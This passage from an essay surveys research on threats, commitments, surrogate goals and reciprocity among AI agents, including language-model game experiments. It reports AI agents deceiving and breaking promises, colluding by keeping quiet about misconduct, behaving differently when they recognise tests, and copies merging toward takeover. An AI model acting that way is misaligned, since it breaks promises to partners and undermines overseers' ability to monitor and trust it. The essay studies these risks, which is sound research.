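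Refusing only some of the time reduces this danger. If the cooperative agent gives in to threats six times in seven, at random, the aggressor averages exactly 50 from making them, so refusing slightly more often makes them unprofitable. The agent then averages about 30 against an aggressor that never backs down, compared with −30 if it always refused. But the agent must know roughly what the aggressor gains and loses to set the rate correctly, and the aggressor has an incentive to mislead it about both.

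### Commitment races

In a contest of threats, whoever commits first does best, and each side knows it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to any threat they believe. The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

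An agent counts as committing first if its rival already knows of the commitment when making its own choice, so the order doesn't depend simply on who acts earlier. An agent that studies its rival carefully before deciding may discover a commitment and adapt to it, when deciding sooner could have forced the rival to adapt instead. Agents would all gain from learning more before they commit, but each gains individually by committing early, when it knows least.

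Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One treats any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution allots as bullying, and the other uses a rival rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, but one of them can use at most 50. Nash's rule gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 100 for one and 50 for the other, so they get about 67 and 33. If the system that can use all 100 will fight for 67 and the other will fight for 50, their demands add up to 117 and they go to war, though neither is aggressive by its own standard.

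People make threats too, and costly fights between them are fairly rare. Kokotajlo gives several reasons not to assume the same will hold for AI systems. A person can't become implacable at will, but an AI system might do so by editing its code. Others may also find an AI system's commitments easier to believe, and its victims may find it harder to hit back. Still, Kokotajlo was unsure how serious the problem is. Critics reply that a sensible agent would not reward a commitment merely because it came first. If enough agents ignore such commitments or band together against those who make them, racing to commit first is no longer worthwhile. This seems right, but it helps only where such agents are common and aggressors know it.

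It might also help to require a waiting period before announced commitments become binding, so that each party could see the others' commitments and withdraw its own. But an agent that had already bound itself would have no reason to take part. Cooperative agents can also accept slightly less than they think is fair from a partner that seems sincere in holding a different standard of fairness, though aggressive agents would then learn to appear sincere.

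### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017 that AI agents could make threats less harmful by caring about something their owners do not. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a business owner, Bob, whose rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to object to Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as to the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

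In the example of the 100 units, the cooperative agent would treat its rival's burning of 10 units as though it had lost 30 of its own. The bargain would still come out at 60 to 40, because the aggressor's threat would be just as effective. But if talks failed, the cooperative agent would actually lose nothing instead of 30. A surrogate goal therefore protects what an agent cares about from destruction but does little to prevent displacement, because an agent that loses 10 units in every bargain will still shrink.

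The aggressor must also believe that the agent cares about the burnt money. Even then, the aggressor has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money, since both threats work equally well. The owner could encourage the switch by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this carries some risk if an aggressor doesn't notice the surrogate goal. Value drift is also a danger, since an agent taught to hate the burning of money might start wasting its owner's resources to prevent it.

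Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal without such side effects. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one ordinary threat, a fraudulent company says it will spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. A good method should make the model give in to the money-burning threats exactly as often as it gave in to the ordinary ones before the method was applied. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Additional training worked best, with a three-step procedure close behind. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context, where it cannot see that the original threat was only to burn money.

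Another 1,216 scenarios mentioned that money might burn but contained no threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for additional training, so the procedure looks safer. The experiment used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also did not address the problem of credibility, because no opponent had to decide whether to believe the models.

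### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have behaved. Two drivers in a game of Chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would refuse. Parties can accept a safe improvement without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise.

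In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) build safe Pareto improvements from "token games". The players first commit to turning each combination of symbolic moves into particular real actions and payments, then choose their symbolic moves. In their example, the second player in a game of Chicken can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. No sensible second player would otherwise choose this option, but its total payoff of 8 is higher than that of any other outcome, so the players can use it and share the payoff.

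| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is halfway between the original payoff and 5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as in the original game and should play the same way. Drivers who would have crashed still "crash", but they lose 2 each instead of 9.

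This method can't improve every game. In the division of 100 units, the two peaceful outcomes already distribute all the units, so neither agent's payoff in them can rise without the other's falling. A proportional change that leaves two of an agent's payoffs fixed must leave all of them fixed, so the fight stays as bad as it was. Sauerberg and Oesterheld address this by having the agents sell a certificate to an outsider. The two agents agree never to fight in reality. If their symbolic game ends in a fight, they share the 100 units peacefully and pay 140 to the certificate holder, which leaves them at −10 and −30 as before. An outsider who put the chance of a fight at 5 percent would pay up to 7 units for the certificate, and the agents could split this money in advance. No real resources would be destroyed, but the agents would need reserves to pay from, and the buyer must have no way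 to provoke the symbolic fight.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player, and found that token games with payments produced safe improvements far more often than earlier methods. But one game may have many safe improvements that favour different players, so the players must bargain over which to choose. Payments tended to make this bargaining harder, because they let the players haggle over every unit gained.

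*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a version in which each agent writes a program to act for it. The programs first compute what they would do by default. If those actions would clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both, which the paper calls renegotiation. Both programs must contain compatible procedures for renegotiation. Two agents whose commitments have already locked them into a war may have left no room for such a procedure.

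### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier for the two sellers, two CliqueBots earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

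*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the early constructions, which include CliqueBot, are brittle. An extra space in the code could make two honest programs defect against each other. Later researchers therefore designed programs that look for proofs about behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Since the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot.

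Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they have enough room to search for a proof, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If the statement "both DupocBots cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself, and each program cooperates when it finds that proof.

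Real programs are much harder to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program and each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Readable code can also support extortion, because it makes aggressive agents' commitments believable too. A general theorem about these games shows that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. A program whose code commits it to fight unless it receives 60 units may therefore be as stable as one that insists on an even split. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

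Duclaux and colleagues also examined partial transparency, in which a program learns only some things about its opponent, perhaps by asking it questions or by knowing which company built it. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation and also made cooperation more common when successful programs spread. They consider this partly a warning, because an AI system that is supposed to report another's misconduct may instead cooperate with it by keeping quiet.

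### Language models with contracts and visible strategies

Language models let researchers test these ideas on agents that nobody built for a particular game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, with results scored from 0 if everyone defected to 1 if everyone cooperated. In single games with no way to make commitments, the models averaged 0.07, and all but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time. The average rose to 0.70 when they could hand their decisions to a mediator whose rules everyone knew, and to 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay one another for particular actions. In a simulated population where the better-scoring models spread, cooperation became almost complete under both arrangements.

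The models did not share the gains from contracts equally. Gemini 3 Flash, run without a reasoning stage, averaged 1.14, more than the payoff for full cooperation, because other players were paying it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56, with a wide margin of error, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice. It did better, at 0.80, once the models that occasionally defected had become rare. Evidently, a generous agent can still agree to a bad deal even when binding agreements protect it from betrayal.

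Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, found a similar division between waste and fairness in a board game between two copies of the same model. The players cross a board of coloured squares, handing in a chip of the matching colour for each square, and can promise to supply chips for some of each other's later moves. The six models broke 32 percent of these promises on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent and the small model Qwen-3-30B broke 94 percent. Automatically enforced contracts raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's score rose by 68 percent, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

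Contracts written in ordinary language and interpreted by a separate model during play could leave players worse off than no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 46 percent of games with these contracts, 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with automatically enforced contracts. Wyse and colleagues think the players relied too heavily on a vague agreement and stopped making the further trades they needed. In another version, where players bargained over their final points, a stronger player that said "take it or leave it" gained 7.4 points on average. The stronger player could reach the goal alone, so it had a better outcome to fall back on if bargaining failed. This is hard bargaining, not coercion, but a cooperative agent in the weaker position would be worse off either way.

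Other experiments made the strategies visible. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time. This is impressive for reading code, but the models were not asked what a program does under threat or with a partner it can safely exploit.

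They then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to maximise it by any means including deception, and some simply to maximise it. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds because they wrote defensive programs. In a simulated population playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the honest and the deceptive agents could hold their position once established. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers drove out both. After the first round, the programs made much less use of the opponent's code, since the agents had learned more from watching the opponent play. Ordinary reciprocity therefore probably explains some of the honest agents' success.

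Glass used written strategies instead of code. One player can split a sum with another or keep it all. A language model reads both players' strategies and judges which choice the first player's strategy requires. Among nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that never shared came last. In this game, receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost, so a cooperative agent lost much more when others misread it as selfish than when it was too generous. Clear wording was therefore valuable. However, most of the nine strategies were cooperative, so the ranking might have been different in a population full of aggressive ones.

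### Can an AI system prove what it will do?

Every one of these experiments guaranteed that the visible program, text or contract was the one that took effect, but real rivals have no such guarantee. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet read as a policy. Its owner might also show inspectors one model and run another, give the inspected model secret instructions, or retrain it the following week. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that this kind of mutual transparency has not yet found practical applications.

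A rival could instead test a copy of the agent by threatening it a thousand times in simulation and counting how often it gives in. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do, and suggest that this may help establish trust. But tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and an agent that recognises a test can behave differently in it. Both problems also affect bargains between people and AI systems.

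An agent can prove a commitment more easily than it can prove its values. In the example of the 100 units, the cooperative agent could deposit 75 units with an escrow service and forfeit them if it ever accepts less than 50 under threat. Giving way would then leave it with 40 − 75 = −35, which is worse than the −30 from a fight. Its rival would only have to check the deposit, not the agent's values or code. But an aggressor can use the same method. Backing down would get it 50 and fighting would get it −10, so if it stood to forfeit a deposit of a little more than 60 by backing down, fighting would be the better option.

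Courts already refuse to enforce contracts to commit crimes, and an escrow service could likewise accept deposits that back refusals but reject those that back threats. This may help cooperative agents more than any advance in reading minds or code. An aggressor could still use a private system without such rules, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* mentions decentralised cryptographic systems that can support commitments but bring their own security risks.

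If only the cooperative agent is open to inspection, how much this hurts it depends on the game. In a single prisoner's dilemma, an open DupocBot defects against any program it cannot analyse, so an opaque rival can't cheat it, and both earn 1. Honest agents that can't show they are honest lose out, since they and the DupocBot could have earned 3 each by cooperating. In a bargain with threats, openness can be an advantage, because an agent that shows its policy of refusing threats deters them, while an opaque aggressor has trouble showing that it has committed itself to fight.

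Full openness, however, reveals more than a refusal policy. A rival that learns the agent would accept 35 units to avoid a long delay will offer 35 and wait. A rival can also search the code for inputs that trick the agent and copy any good methods. If it sees that the agent will never strike first, it can stop spending money on its own defenses and spend it on growth.

A cooperative agent would therefore do better to prove a few things about itself and keep the rest private. It could publish its refusal to yield to threats and its record of keeping contracts, but reveal what a deal is worth to it only to partners that do the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites theoretical work in which such conditional disclosure sustains efficient agreements. If most honest agents could prove such things, refusing to disclose anything would be a reason for suspicion. For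 now it is only a weak reason, because even honest agents have few reliable ways to prove anything about themselves.

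## Reciprocity: when repeated dealings reward cooperation

An agent that cannot prove its honesty in advance can still show it over time by dealing honestly with the same partners. Repetition also changes the incentives. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma between two sellers, lying earned more whatever the other seller did. If the two expect to meet again, a seller that lies today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow.

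### What repetition is worth

If the sellers face the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), with a 90 percent chance of another round after each one, a pairing lasts ten rounds on average. The best-known strategy for this game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It beat far more elaborate programs to win the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

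Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, so over an average of ten rounds each expects 3 × 10 = 30 points. Against a constant defector, tit for tat gets 0 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 9. The defector gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 14.

| Expected total for | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
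|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 10 |

A lone defector among reciprocators earns 14 points while they earn 30 from one another, so it can't spread. Arriving in a group doesn't help, because defectors earn only 10 from one another. A lone reciprocator among defectors also fails, but only by 9 points to 10. If a share p of its dealings are with other reciprocators, it averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 once p is above 1/21, or just under 5 percent. Reciprocators can be a tiny part of the population as long as they meet one another that often. If everyone meets at random, they have to make up about 6 percent of the population, because defectors then meet them too and sometimes earn 14.

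With a 99 percent chance of another round, the cluster would grow if half a percent of its members' dealings were with each other. With a 50 percent chance, more than a fifth would have to be.

If the chance of another round is w, a constant defector earns 5 + w/(1 − w) against a tit-for-tat player, while a cooperator earns 3/(1 − w). Constant defection therefore earns more if w is below 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, which is better than cooperating if w is below 2/3. A population of tit-for-tat players is safe from every other strategy only when w is at least 2/3. A population of constant defectors is safe from a lone invader at any w.

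Players decide whether to cooperate based partly on how likely they think another round is. When a manufacturer starts to fail, even its best customers may find reasons not to pay, since they don't expect to need it again. Partners may likewise start to cheat a cooperative agent that is visibly losing ground, which can speed up its displacement. A known end date also undermines cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

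A scrupulous agent can't retaliate against a cheat by lying, but it can demand payment in advance, inspect every delivery or take its business elsewhere. If these responses leave the cheat no better off than mutual defection would, they support cooperation as effectively as lying would.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for tat works badly when accidents happen. Suppose a parcel goes missing and the buyer takes this for fraud. The buyer retaliates, the seller retaliates for that, and the two keep taking turns punishing each other, averaging 2.5 per round instead of 3. Another accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. In a very long game with occasional accidents, the four combinations of moves are equally common, so two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 each, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins.

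Generous tit for tat forgives some defections at random. If it forgives one in ten, a quarrel between two such players lasts ten rounds on average, and if it forgives one in three, three rounds. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* credits this forgiveness with making the generous version more stable than the strict one when players make mistakes. But too much forgiveness rewards cheating. A rival that alternates between cheating and cooperating gets 5 each time it cheats, then 3 if its partner forgives it or 0 if not. If the partner forgives a share q of defections, the rival averages (5 + 3q)/2 per round, which is more than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation once q is above one third.

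Another strategy, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 and changes it otherwise. Two such players recover quickly when one defects by mistake. Both defect in the next round, and the low payoff makes both return to cooperating. However, a player that defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 and so keeps defecting. A cooperative AI would have to give up some of its values to adopt this strategy, but not to adopt generous tit for tat.

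### Extortion and generosity

Reciprocity looks like a game between equals, and for decades researchers assumed that no simple strategy could force a partner to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. In a very long game, a player who remembers only the last round can choose its probabilities of cooperating so that

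own average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1)

whatever the partner does. The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three points above that floor for every one its partner gains. To achieve this it cooperates with probability 11/13 after a round in which both cooperated, 1/2 after its partner cheated it, 7/26 after it cheated its partner, and never after both defected. The partner does best by cooperating every time, which earns it about 1.91 per round and the extortioner 3.73. A longer memory gives the partner no advantage.

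As the factor rises, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but the partner's score falls toward 1, so the partner has less and less to gain by cooperating. At a factor of 1 the shares are equal, and tit for tat is one of the strategies that enforce this equal split.

How well extortion works depends on how the partner learns. Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if it adjusts its play to raise its own score without considering why its opponent behaves as it does. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, every such player ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 per round against the extortioner's 3.94. A player that recognises the extortion can defect until the extortioner offers better terms. With a factor of 3, defecting lowers the victim's score by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. This is pointless if the extortioner has fixed its strategy.

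If a company retrains its sales agent every week on earnings, the agent is an evolutionary player in this sense. Each retraining would push it toward accepting the extortioner's terms, and it would stay fully cooperative while its rival earned about twice as much. The company could prevent this by training the agent to refuse bad terms even at a short-term loss.

People also give in to extortion by machines. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments that paired people with computer players. In long games where people knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Perhaps people see little point in punishing a program.

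Extortion does much worse when successful strategies spread, because extortioners then have to deal with each other. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) describes a generous counterpart to extortion. When the relationship yields less than the payoff for full cooperation, which is 3 here, the generous player takes the larger share of the loss. Suppose it loses five points for every three its partner loses, and meets an extortioner with a factor of 3. Solving the two players' payoff equations together gives these averages per round.

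| Average for | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 2 |
| Generous player | 1.33 | 3 |

When a generous player meets an extortioner, the generous player earns 1.33 and the extortioner earns 2. But against either type of opponent, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would. It falls behind overall only when there are so few players that games between the two types make up most of the play. The extortioner earns more when there are just two players, but with five or more, even a single generous player among extortioners earns more than they do.

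Stewart and Plotkin proved that a generous strategy of this kind can resist replacement by any other strategy in a large population if it loses somewhat less than twice as much as its partner. In a population of ten, the limit is about 1.7 times as much. In simulations that allowed any strategy based only on the previous round, all but the smallest populations spent more than a hundred times as long near these robust generous strategies as expected by chance. The proof assumes that payoff differences only weakly affect which strategies are copied, but the simulations also covered stronger effects.

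Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortioners persist only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer in their simulations. In larger populations, extortioners can even help cooperation evolve. They can spread by chance among constant defectors, because both types earn the same there, and cooperative strategies can then replace the extortioners.

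Extortion can succeed when the players belong to two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living in them. When the microbes adapted faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90 percent of the surplus on average, because the microbes kept adjusting to the hosts' demands. Fast-learning AI agents could be extorted in the same way.

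These results are less reassuring for AI for two reasons. First, a million agents in a market may all run on models from four companies, in which case the number of independent strategies is closer to four than to a million. Second, some markets reward being ahead of a rival, for example by showing the top seller first. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that extortioners are harder to discipline under such conditions.

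Copies of an AI system might also recognise one another. Hilbe and colleagues mention work by Adami and Hintze on strategies that extort only opponents without a shared tag. If the extortioners in the table cooperated among themselves, they would earn 3 from each other instead of 1. The generous players would then need to start with more than five eighths of the population to win, rather than almost none of it. An aggressive agent that cooperates with its copies is therefore a much more dangerous rival than one that cheats everybody.

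### Language models in repeated games

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. Most began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone else, and the higher scorers multiplied at the expense of the lower. Before each move, the models received the rules, the history with that opponent and the chance that the game would end after that round, which varied between tournaments. The more advanced pair of models cooperated at these rates:

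| Chance that the game ends after a round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 85 percent | 88 percent |
| 25 percent | 77 percent | 87 percent |
| 75 percent | 2 percent | 96 percent |

In the last case there was only a 25 percent chance of another round, far below the level needed to sustain tit for tat. Gemini worked this out and almost always defected. It grew from 2 copies to 16, and the other 8 survivors were a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini kept trying to build trust and had died out by the third phase. In the tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, it finished with three copies and Gemini with two.

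The cooperative agent's mistake was to act as if its dealings would continue. An AI committed to honest dealing couldn't have copied Gemini, but it could have declined to trade with strangers it would probably never see again. The tournament did not allow agents to decline, so it shows what happens to a cooperative agent that must deal with everyone.

Another tournament included Claude 3 Haiku, the same two models, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a random player. After an opponent cheated it, Claude cooperated in the next round 63 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 percent and Gemini 9 percent. At the end, the twenty places held six copies each of Gemini and the guessing program, five of Claude and three of GPT-4o mini. Claude and GPT-4o mini both forgave more than the one third of the time that is safe in a long game, so a rival that cheated every other round could have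 exploited either, but here their partners were mostly cooperative. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of two or three copies may be luck.

All three models were old or small by late 2026. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested newer ones differently. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which then played matches of 1,000 rounds. In a simulated population of twelve agents using these strategies, agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, and the simulation ran until all twelve agents were of one type. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this 500 times for each condition, starting with either four agents of each type or eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. With noise, each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping. The table gives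 the percentage of runs that aggressive and cooperative agents won when the models wrote strategies from a plain prompt.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Equal start, no noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 and 49 | 12 and 47 | 60 and 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 and 49 | 24 and 38 | 61 and 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 and 42 | 36 and 32 | 63 and 20 |
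| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 and 53 | 22 and 38 | 52 and 25 |
| Expected if strategy made no difference | 33 and 33 | 67 and 17 | 67 and 17 |

Without noise, cooperative agents did far better than their starting numbers would suggest, even when aggressive agents outnumbered them four to one, as the invasion calculation predicts for such long matches. With noise, the aggressive majority usually won, but only about as often as it would have by chance. Mistakes seem to have removed most of the reward for cooperating without giving aggression a clear advantage. That still leaves cooperative agents in a poor position if they start as a minority.

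Aggressive strategies improved when the models criticised and rewrote their own work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the author, their earnings rose from 61 to 91 percent of what cooperative strategies earned, and they won 59 percent of the noiseless runs with an aggressive majority, up from 12 percent. They improved partly because they defected less against one another. The rewritten strategies averaged 2.43 points against each other, which is impossible for players that mostly defect together.

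The evidence on differences between companies is less consistent. In both of these studies, Google's models tended to be more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar cites an experiment on older models in which OpenAI's were the least cooperative of three companies', and another, with hundreds of agents, in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group as a whole. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also found that competitive play is becoming similar across companies and generations while cooperation is not. Its prompts stated that the game would last exactly ten rounds, which gives a calculating player a reason to defect that was absent from Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, where the ending was uncertain. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses four models, including GPT-5.2 and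 Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine how sensitive such results are to the simulation's design. A ranking of companies by how cooperative their models are is probably unreliable unless it holds across several designs.

### Does competition itself produce cooperative values?

In the December 2025 talk that compared the prospects of kind and ruthless AI systems, Millidge applied this kind of reasoning much more broadly, arguing that harsh competition produced human values in the first place. This was a reply to pessimists such as Scott Alexander, who fear that such competition will strip away every value that doesn't help an agent multiply. Affection and friendship help animals that depend on each other in hard times. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone becoming too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as honour and justice, which they could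 teach to people who had never worked out the reasons behind them.

Millidge also doubts that competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in a largely uniform ocean, yet there are a great many species. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success. This suggests that competition can preserve variety, but not that it favours kindness, since the variety includes parasites.

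For cooperation to evolve, Millidge thinks several conditions must hold. They fit AI systems unevenly.

Reciprocity requires roughly equal power, because a much stronger agent may lose little when its partner retaliates. Suppose a strong agent gets more than 1 per round when its partner stops cooperating, perhaps because it can do the work itself. With a 90 percent chance of another round, cheating becomes the better choice once that payoff exceeds about 2.8, just short of the 3 it would get by cooperating. AI systems could easily be this unequal, since one company may have a thousand times another's computing power. Coalitions of weaker agents may still restrain a strong one. But Millidge notes that human empires stayed small because rulers had to trust generals who might rebel, and an AI could avoid this limit by sending out copies of itself. By cooperating, the copies would then become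 so powerful that they no longer needed to cooperate with others. Millidge thinks it quite possible that everything eventually merges into a single mind.

Dealings must also leave both sides better off. People want many things at different times, so they nearly always have something to trade. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples have much less to offer each other. A commenter pointed out that they could still merge into one agent that values paperclips and staples according to each side's bargaining power, which might suit both better than fighting. The merged agent would give very little weight to the goals of a small or weak party.

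Identification may matter more to honest AI agents than good memory does. An AI system can keep a perfect record of its dealings for decades, and if it expects to last indefinitely, there is no final round in which to cheat. Both should favor cooperation, but a reputation is useful only if partners know whose it is. An agent that can make a fresh copy under a new name for every fraud never has to face its victims again, so for each copy the chance of another round is close to zero. If partners could trace every copy to its owner, copying would instead discourage fraud, because one fraud would put the business of all the copies at risk.

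Speed can also either help or hurt cooperation. Fast agents can fit more rounds into a day, which makes future rounds matter more relative to the gain from cheating once. But they can also cheat many times before anyone notices. In the standard example with a 90 percent chance of another round, defecting scores higher than cooperating if the victim takes seven rounds to respond. An AI that trades every millisecond could finish seven rounds before a human supervisor had read the first message.

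AI systems might communicate far better than people by exchanging their internal states directly, and might catch lies by inspecting each other's workings. Millidge suggests this could make deception nearly impossible, though agents from rival companies cannot yet do it reliably.

The last condition, limited computing power, is the least obvious. Millidge regards a rule such as "do not steal" as a shortcut that spares people from working out each time whether stealing would benefit them. An agent that could easily work this out would not need the rule. It might still cooperate nearly always, but only after checking that cooperation served its interests. Language models already show some of this self-interested reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues found that, in games with contracts, mediators and similar arrangements, the models they tested justified most of their decisions at least partly by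 self-interest.

One commenter thought that Millidge had conflated two kinds of cooperation. Some people value friendship for itself, and others are friendly because they have found that it benefits them. The second kind is a habit, which people readily drop when they find something that works better. An AI that cooperates out of habit will stop when cooperating no longer benefits it, even if it has behaved well for years. Competition can reward cooperative conduct without favouring agents that value cooperation, and the tournaments measure only conduct. A company choosing an agent may be unable to tell the two kinds apart until cheating would benefit the agent.

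The most serious objection is that reciprocity gives an agent little reason to deal fairly with those who cannot reward or punish it. The honest delivery agent has a reason to deal fairly with a chain of 500 shops, but hardly any with a single shop that will close next month. Another commenter pointed to how people treat other animals, which cannot retaliate or choose to deal with someone else. Humans evolved to cooperate with one another and still built factory farms. In the comments, a defender of the talk claimed only that competition can produce goodness and sometimes has.

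If people become economically useless to AI systems, they will have no way to repay good treatment, like the failing shop or the farm animal. An AI that looks after them anyway will use resources it doesn't get back, while competing with AIs that don't look after them. Repeated dealings can give an AI a reason to stay honest with its equals, but something else has to sustain its care for those too weak to repay it.

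## Selection among agents: which kinds of good conduct survive

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favor selfish AI systems over ones that look after people, even if nobody sets out to build selfish ones. The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote in 1970 that selection happens whenever individuals differ, pass on their traits, and multiply faster with some traits than with others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies run many versions at once, build new versions from old ones and keep whichever do best. An agent told never to break the law has fewer ways to make money than one told not to get caught, so the second kind will tend to spread.

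Animals also help their relatives without being repaid, but Hendrycks thought kinship would protect people no better than reciprocity would, because AI systems are not related to people.

### Breeding or natural selection?

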